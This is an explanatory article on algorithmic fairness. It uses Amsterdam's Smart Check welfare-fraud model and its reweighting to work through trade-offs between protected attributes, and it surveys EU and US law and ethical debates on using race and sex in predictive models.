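The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality. It weighted the training records so that mistakes on some would count more than mistakes on others during training. Among investigation-worthy applications, it raised the weight of records of people with a Western nationality and lowered the weight of those of people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among the other applications.

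A common formula for such weights is

weight = (cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated) / (actual cases)

Suppose the training data label 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants "investigation-worthy". If group and label were unrelated, 50 applicants in each group would have that label.

| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 cases, weight 50/40 = 1.25 | 60 cases, weight 50/60 = 0.83 |
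| Non-Western | 60 cases, weight 50/60 = 0.83 | 40 cases, weight 50/40 = 1.25 |

After weighting, each of the four cells counts as 50 cases, and nationality no longer predicts the outcome.

The model still receives no information about nationality, so the weights can only affect it through the other inputs. Suppose 50 of the 200 people have had several addresses. Forty are non-Western, of whom 26 are investigation-worthy, and ten are Western, of whom four are investigation-worthy. Without weights, the model gives all 50 a score of 30/50, or 60%, and flags them. With weights, the investigation-worthy cases count as 26 × 0.83 + 4 × 1.25 = 26.7 and the others as 14 × 1.25 + 6 × 0.83 = 22.5. The score drops to 54%, just below the 56% cut-off, so the model flags none of them. The ten Western applicants benefit too, because the model cannot tell them apart from the other 40.

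The reweighting uses migration background only in training. Whether it makes the scores more accurate depends on the labels. If caseworkers mislabelled non-Western applicants more often, the weights may offset the error, but if the labels are right, 60% was the correct score and 54% is too low.

Reweighting worked as intended in the city's tests, where Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. According to its Algorithm Register entry, it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. However, men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

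Two other gaps grew. One was in the share of flags that were wrong, which was already higher for Dutch applicants. To wrongly flag fewer non-Dutch applicants, the model has to flag fewer of them overall, and it drops the flags closest to the cut-off first. These are the least reliable, so the remaining flags on non-Dutch applicants are right more often.

Not every change to a model involves this kind of trade-off, although Lighthouse describes it as mathematically guaranteed. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, a model cannot be equal on all of these measures, but a change can still narrow several gaps at once. For example, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants narrows both the selection gap and the false-positive gap.

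Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than non-parents before reweighting, and this gap also grew afterwards. A spokesperson for the city told the reporters that its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications (from June to August according to Lighthouse, or April to July according to the Algorithm Register). The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to uncover a problem. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

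Part of the poor performance has a simple cause. The model learned from records in which about half the cases were investigation-worthy. If the true figure among all applicants is 7%, and the inputs are otherwise equally informative, the odds behind each score have to shrink accordingly:

0.56/0.44 × 7/93 = 0.096, a chance of about 9%

About nine in ten applications at the cut-off would then be sound. Lighthouse concludes that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

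Reweighting alone cannot explain why the bias reversed, because the city had already reweighted the data when its tests showed men at a disadvantage. The model did not change between those tests and the pilot, and the city never adjusted it for gender, so the difference must come from the applicants, how staff judged their applications, or chance.

A general fall in genuine errors would not have reversed the nationality gap. A group's false positive share is the share of its members flagged, multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. In the tests after reweighting, the two groups had similar false positive shares, but flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, so the model must have flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants. If genuine errors then became rarer to the same degree in both groups, most flags in both would be wrong, and non-Dutch applicants would have the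 higher false positive share. In the pilot, Dutch applicants had the higher share, so something else probably changed differently for the two groups.

The gender gap could well be due to chance. If half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 18.3% of the women and 15% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men, a relative gap of 22%. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Some of the earlier gaps may be equally uncertain.

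Accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same cases.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot would stop. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant. Members of the team had wanted another year to refine the model, but its manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. Bagchi (2025), in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a report for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, also says the pilot stopped because of the risk of discrimination. The report cites the city's audit office, which found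 that Amsterdam's governing executive had not itself made the difficult decisions about whether to use certain algorithms, although these were political choices.

The city went back to screening by caseworkers, even though it had found that they were biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that this also meant choosing a biased process. Anke van der Vliet, of the council that represents benefit recipients, agreed that the old process discriminated. Her group had still opposed the model, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using it to check everyone was disproportionate.

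### Models that used nationality or language directly

Amsterdam designed Smart Check to avoid the mistakes of earlier Dutch systems that did use sensitive characteristics. In the childcare benefits scandal, the national tax authority's risk model included whether a parent had Dutch nationality. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned in 2021.

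Rotterdam used a model to score its welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021, according to *rotterdam risk score*, an interactive version of that model. The inputs included recipients' languages, relationships and mental health history and, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, their fluency in Dutch. Language skill is partly a proxy for ethnicity. Lighthouse found the model biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, and Rotterdam said it had never tested for such bias. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

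A model that uses nationality directly can raise the risk score of everyone in a group, including people whose other details are unremarkable. Smart Check did not have nationality as an input, but it still reproduced a pattern by nationality through its other inputs. The Dutch cases do not show how much difference the direct input made, because the models varied in many other ways and nobody published the same model with and without it. Researchers did make that comparison for citizenship using the Swiss job-seeker data, and removing citizenship narrowed the selection gap.

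### Correcting one attribute and disturbing another

Making a classifier fairer on one protected attribute can make it less fair on others, as with the widening gap for parents in Amsterdam. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023), Chen, Zhang, Sarro and Harman applied existing fairness methods to one protected attribute at a time and measured the effect on the attributes the methods ignored. Fairness on the ignored attributes fell in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3%.

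The average is less striking than it sounds. If a method only changed the model's predictions at random, and every change in the gap counted, the gap on an ignored attribute would widen about half the time. The methods did harm less often when the correlation between the targeted attribute and the ignored one was more positive, which is better evidence that the attributes are connected. If two attributes always had the same value, correcting the gap on one would also correct the gap on the other.

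The gaps change because the groups overlap. Everyone has a nationality and either has children or does not, so a change in who is flagged by nationality also changes who is flagged among parents. In this invented example of 400 people, each of the first four rows gives the number wrongly flagged out of 100. The other rows give the resulting false positive shares.

| | Original model | Nationality corrected | Both corrected |
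|---|---|---|---|
| Western, no children | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Western, children | 12 | 22 | 22 |
| Non-Western, no children | 18 | 8 | 22 |
| Non-Western, children | 22 | 22 | 8 |
| All Western | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| All non-Western | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| All without children | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| All with children | 17% | 22% | 15% |

The original model puts non-Western applicants at a 10-point disadvantage. Correcting this removes ten wrong flags from non-Western people without children and adds ten to Western people with children. The nationality gap closes, but the gap between people with and without children grows from 4 points to 14. This could happen if the inputs that lost influence, such as the number of addresses, were common among non-Western people without children.

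Correcting for both attributes closes both gaps, but the widest difference between the four smaller groups is 14 points in every column. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised this problem in a letter before the pilot. He warned that reweighting might reduce bias against people with a migration background as a whole and still leave the model unfair to women in that group.

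Corrections for several attributes tend to add up instead of being tailored to each combination. In the earlier calculation of selection thresholds, a penalty on the gap between men and women led to thresholds of 60% for men and 40% for women. Suppose the model also selects older people too often, and the developer adds an equal penalty for age. If half of each sex is older, the thresholds become

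older men: 50 + 10 + 10 = 70%

older women: 50 − 10 + 10 = 50%

younger men: 50 + 10 − 10 = 50%

younger women: 50 − 10 − 10 = 30%

The two adjustments cancel out for older women and younger men, who face the same threshold as they would with no correction. If the original model was particularly unfair to older women, the adjustments don't reduce that unfairness. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* derives a general rule of this kind, in which the threshold depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities that a person belongs to each group. A developer can instead add a penalty for each combination of groups, but each combination must include enough people to estimate its error rate.

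Smart Check's pilot was too small to compare groups defined by several attributes at once. As with the clinical models, the groups shrink quickly as attributes are combined, and five yes/no attributes would split the 1,600 applicants into 32 groups of about 50 on average. The city gave Lighthouse totals for only one attribute at a time, so they can't be used to check whether de Zwart was right about migrant women.

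A developer can check whether a correction moved a gap by scoring the same applicants with the old and new models, which rules out a change in the population. Retraining each model several times on resampled records then shows how much its gaps vary by chance. The Amsterdam analysis for parents is better evidence of a moved gap than the pilot because it compared two versions of the model, although Lighthouse does not give a margin of error. The pilot's reversal came from comparing the reweighted model on new applicants with the original model on earlier ones. The city's totals covered both versions and three sets of records, including the pilot. Running the original model on the pilot applications would help show whether reweighting caused the reversal. If the original model also wrongly flagged more women and Dutch applicants, the new applicants or the way staff judged them would be a likelier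 cause.

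## Law and the dispute over group-aware models

Amsterdam used applicants' migration background to test and reweight its fraud model, but the model never received that information when it scored an application. The law also distinguishes between collecting a sensitive attribute, testing a finished model with it, training with it, and giving it to the model at prediction. European and American rules are both strict about the last of these, but they differ on the others.

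| Stage | EU, race | EU, sex | US lenders, race or sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | banned unless an exception applies | allowed on ordinary grounds | banned for most loans, required for many home loans |
| Testing | allowed if strictly necessary to detect bias | allowed on ordinary grounds | allowed in a self-test |
| Training | allowed if strictly necessary to correct bias | allowed on ordinary grounds | no specific rule, but a broad ban on considering either |
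| Prediction | worse treatment banned, with narrow exceptions | the same, and no effect allowed on insurance premiums | banned |

### Sensitive data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so organisations can process them on the same grounds as other personal data. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses the same categories.

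Article 10(5) of the AI Act created an exception for bias. It let developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, process special categories when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. It deleted that paragraph and put a broader one, Article 4a, in its place. The exception now also covers developers of other AI systems, and organisations that only use a system. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can therefore use its patients' ethnicity to check the model for bias, if it meets the same six conditions as a developer:

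- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
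- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The deletion condition suits using sensitive attributes only in training much better than using them at prediction. A developer can reweight the training records, check the gaps and then delete the race column. A model that takes race as an input, or a system with separate thresholds by race, needs the race of every new person. The ban on sharing probably prevents an organisation from handing such records to outside auditors, but the organisation could still run the auditors' tests itself and return totals, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse.

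Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems do have that duty, but the Omnibus delayed it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They may use sensitive data before then to prepare. The EU's data protection bodies reviewed the proposal in January 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, recommended keeping the use of such data strictly necessary and clearly limited.

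Permission to process data does not make unequal treatment lawful. EU directives ban direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of race or sex. They also ban indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Using a different hiring threshold for each group would be subject to the ban on direct discrimination. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. It accepted a similar rule in *Marschall* (1997) because employers had to consider each man's circumstances before applying the preference.

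### *Test-Achats* and the price of insurance

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same for the same cover, but it let countries exempt insurers if reliable statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged it. On 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice struck down the exemption, with effect from 21 December 2012.

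The Council of the EU had argued that men and women might not be in comparable situations, because their insurance risks can differ. The Court replied that the directive was based on the premise that they were comparable, and that an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. The Court did not find the statistics wrong. Its adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had argued that insurers often use sex as a proxy for habits and living conditions that are harder to record.

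The ruling has opposite effects on women in different markets. Suppose young men cost a car insurer €600 a year and young women €400, and the insurer covers equal numbers of each. At a shared price of €500, each woman pays €100 more than her risk justifies. With pensions that pay a yearly income for life, a shared rate tends to help women, who live longer on average and used to receive less per year.

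The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still let insurers collect data on sex and use it internally, for example to check that they hold enough money for future claims. Insurers may also price on factors that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if these affect risk in their own right. A model could still use such a factor partly as a proxy for sex, and averaging the attribute out addresses this problem.

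### Treatment and impact in the United States

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that disproportionately affects a protected group and lacks a legitimate justification. Giving a model race as an input risks a disparate-treatment claim, but omitting race can still lead to a disparate-impact claim if the model's results are unequal.

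The Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer's diploma and test requirements, which had no proven link to job performance, excluded many Black workers. The Court later extended this reasoning to age discrimination at work and to housing, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Court has never decided whether this reasoning applies to credit.

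The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending by race, sex, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. According to the FDIC, lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race or sex. They may ask in a self-test of their own compliance, and CFPB rules require them to request monitoring data for loans secured by the applicant's home. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, a lender may not judge creditworthiness using information it is barred from obtaining.

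The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) prohibits lenders from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", unless another law permits it. This wording is broad enough to cover a fairness penalty that uses race to choose a model's weights, though it does not mention model training. Lenders may, however, consider immigration status, and a statistically sound scoring system may use age if it does not count being 62 or over against an applicant.

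Since 1991, US federal law has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, sex, religion or national origin. The separate thresholds that Lipton and colleagues favour would therefore be unlawful wherever a hiring model counts as such a test.

In 2023, the Supreme Court ended most of universities' freedom to use race in admissions when it ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions*. The majority held that the universities' aims were too vague for courts to measure, that race worked against some applicants, and that the programmes had no end point. It let applicants write about how race had affected their lives, but warned universities that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Courts review government use of sex less strictly than use of race, and Wisconsin's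 highest court allowed a gender-based risk score in *State v. Loomis*.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The CFPB removed it from the credit rules in April 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

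The CFPB argues that the credit statute contains no language about effects, and that the old rule relied only on the statute's legislative history. The CFPB's opponents can also cite that history, because a 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that two housing and community groups and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, filed a lawsuit in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July, and the parties will file arguments until January 2027. The site expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed on 29 October.

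The change weakens one reason for testing models. Under disparate-impact law, a company whose practice produces unequal results may have to show that the practice serves a real business need, and it can still lose if an equally effective practice would do less harm. Because of model multiplicity, a lender can often find a less harmful model, but only by comparing the models' results for each group. Housing law still gives home lenders this reason to test. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims over employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment discrimination law in 1991.

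The new credit rule also restricts group-aware lending. Companies could previously run special programmes for groups who would otherwise probably be refused credit, defined by a shared characteristic such as race. Under CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define these groups. The revised commentary also still does not protect the use of neutral inputs as deliberate stand-ins for a protected attribute. A lender that predicts applicants' gender to help women, as in the study by Kelley and colleagues, would therefore be at risk.

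### Disagreements about facts

Žliobaitė and Custers (2016) point out that regulation's aim of collecting as little sensitive data as possible conflicts with its aim of preventing discrimination. In *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination...*, they argue that developers need the sensitive attribute to build a fair model, although the finished model should not require it.

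Suppose an employer's past monthly salaries, in euros, followed

2,000 + 100 × (years of education) − 400 for members of an ethnic minority

and the minority's share of the staff falls by 5 points with each extra year of education. By the formula from the loan example, a model that leaves out ethnicity gives education a weight of 100 + (−400) × (−0.05) = 120, so it still underpays the minority, who have less education on average. If the developer includes ethnicity in training, the penalty becomes visible, and the developer can remove it and keep the weight of 100.

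The mathematics is not in dispute, and Article 4a now allows developers to do this with ethnicity. But removing the penalty is right only if the penalty reflects discrimination. If the minority had less work experience and the records left experience out, part of the 400 would come from that difference, and the model alone could not show how much.

Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, give an example in which the attribute helps women at prediction too. In their invented hiring data, women are about a third of applicants. They make up 27% of the people a model selects when it has gender as an input, and 17% when it does not. As in the loan example, women in the data have less experience than men with similar prospects. But the recorded outcome is whether the company hired someone, so the aware model's higher accuracy (77% against 74%) only means that it matches past recruiters'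 decisions more often.

Höltgen and Oliver found the opposite for job seekers, where removing gender narrowed the selection gap. These results do not conflict, because the two groups' prospects differed in opposite directions in the two cases. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* recommends starting with every potentially relevant variable, including sensitive ones. That is reasonable for testing, but it does not establish that the finished model should keep the sensitive variables.

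Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors argue that blind models and forced parity can both harm the groups they are meant to protect. Blind models do this when their recidivism scores overstate women's risk. Forced parity would do it in the earlier loan example, where the ideal aware rule lends to half of group A and nobody in group B. To equalise the selection rates, the bank would have to lend to the 100 people in B with the best prospects, and 60 of them would default, which can damage a borrower's credit record for years.

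They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using the attribute where it helps, and then applying one threshold to everyone based on costs and benefits. The case for a single threshold depends on the setting, including whether the labels are biased and how much a default hurts compared with a refused loan.

### Disagreements about values

Even with perfect predictions, people could disagree about whether equal shares of loans or training places matter in themselves. A lender that considers only the risk to each borrower would refuse all of group B. A city that wants to reduce a long-standing difference in wealth might accept some defaults to help the 40 people who would repay. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Goel and co-authors propose asking people how much efficiency they would give up for a more equal distribution, and they surveyed Americans about free rides to court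 for defendants. But a minority may reasonably object to leaving its treatment to majority opinion.

Höltgen and Oliver place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use the sensitive attribute. One reply is that leaving it out is also a choice, and that women whom a blind score wrongly refuses deserve a justification too. The question is then whether charging a woman more because of her sex is worse than charging her the same higher price because the model ignored it.

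Philosophers have offered several reasons to think that using sex in a model is morally different from using other predictors. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), argues that a distinction is wrong when it demeans people, which depends on a group's history and social standing. A penalty for being a woman may therefore be worse than an equal penalty for being a man. Another objection is that group statistics fail to treat people as individuals. That objection applies to every model, since a credit history also predicts one person's behaviour from other people's. Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), answers that treating people as individuals means giving weight to the choices they have made. Past repayments reflect such choices, but sex does not.

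Neither argument settles the medical cases. Including race in a cancer risk score can lead to more screening for Black patients without demeaning anyone, and doctors use age, which nobody chooses, in most risk scores. Critics who still oppose including race in such a score do so for reasons other than worse outcomes for the patient.

### Categories and privacy

Some critics object to classifying people by race at all. In *Racial Categories in Machine Learning* (2019), Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes argue that racial categories in the United States are political creations that assign unequal status. In their view, a developer who ignores the categories stops measuring the inequality, while one who uses them helps keep them in place. They suggest looking for patterns of segregation in the data instead, such as in where people live, and correcting for those.

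People with very different politics have also criticized racial and ethnic categories as crude. In the admissions ruling, the Supreme Court's majority complained that "Asian" combines South Asian and East Asian applicants, and that "Hispanic" is arbitrary. In the *Gender Shades* study, facial analysis researchers grouped faces by skin type because racial labels change over time and between places, according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

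Whether a better measure can replace race in a given model is a factual question, and cystatin C largely replaced it in kidney tests. But where officials, employers or police treat people according to a crude category, testing for discrimination requires data on that category. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not use ethnic origin or race as a variable, which makes it hard for researchers there to check an algorithm for racial gaps.

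Privacy advocates worry about how the data will be used later. The Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jewish residents. No developer can promise that a future government will respect today's limits. A developer can reduce the risk by collecting the attribute from a small volunteer sample used only for testing, but volunteers may differ from other people. Wang, Yin and colleagues note that some applicants withhold their gender when applying for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex. They also warn that guessing the missing values can make a model's bias look larger or smaller than it is.

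The size of these risks is partly a factual question, but how much privacy to give up for a more reliable check is a value judgment. People who fear exposure may judge this differently from people who fear being wrongly refused.

### How far group-aware design is lawful

American legal scholars disagree about when group-aware model design counts as discrimination. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), warn that courts could treat most fairness methods as affirmative action, which the Constitution allows government bodies to use only with a strong justification. They suggest relying on public-contracting cases, which let governments use race to remedy specific discrimination they can document. Suppose an audit shows that biased records make a city's model score qualified Black applicants 5 points too low. The city could then defend a 5-point correction, but not a 15-point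 correction meant to equalise selection rates. The Supreme Court's 2023 admissions ruling still recognised remedying specific, identified discrimination as a legitimate aim.

Xiang's *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) warns that a rule based only on whether a model uses protected attributes could permit biased models that ignore those attributes and prohibit attempts to correct them. She recommends giving more attention to causes, so that courts can ask whether a correction removes the effect of discrimination.

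In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Pauline Kim (2022) argues that the legal analysis of race-aware models should not start from affirmative action. Developers can consider race when they choose which outcome to predict or which records to include, without treating anyone worse because of it. When a hospital discovers that predicting costs disadvantages Black patients and switches to predicting illness, white patients who lose a place had no right to be ranked by the flawed score. Her argument is supported by the fact that many models can be equally accurate, because a person accepted by only one of them has little basis for claiming that it was the correct one.

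The legal risk of a correction also depends on its timing. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment. Kim reads the case as protecting people who had already taken the test. On that reading, employers remain free to redesign a model before they use it.

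Kim wrote before the 2023 admissions ruling, whose warning about indirect methods could apply to a model that developers trained to reach a racial target. But a federal appeals court that year upheld a selective Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, although the school board had adopted it partly to increase diversity, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case. A model trained with a fairness penalty falls between these two situations, because the finished rule does not use race but the training procedure used each person's race. Future rulings can settle the part of this dispute that concerns what courts will do. The rest is about whether equality requires the law to ignore race or to prevent a disadvantaged group from falling further behind, and American judges have disagreed about that for decades.
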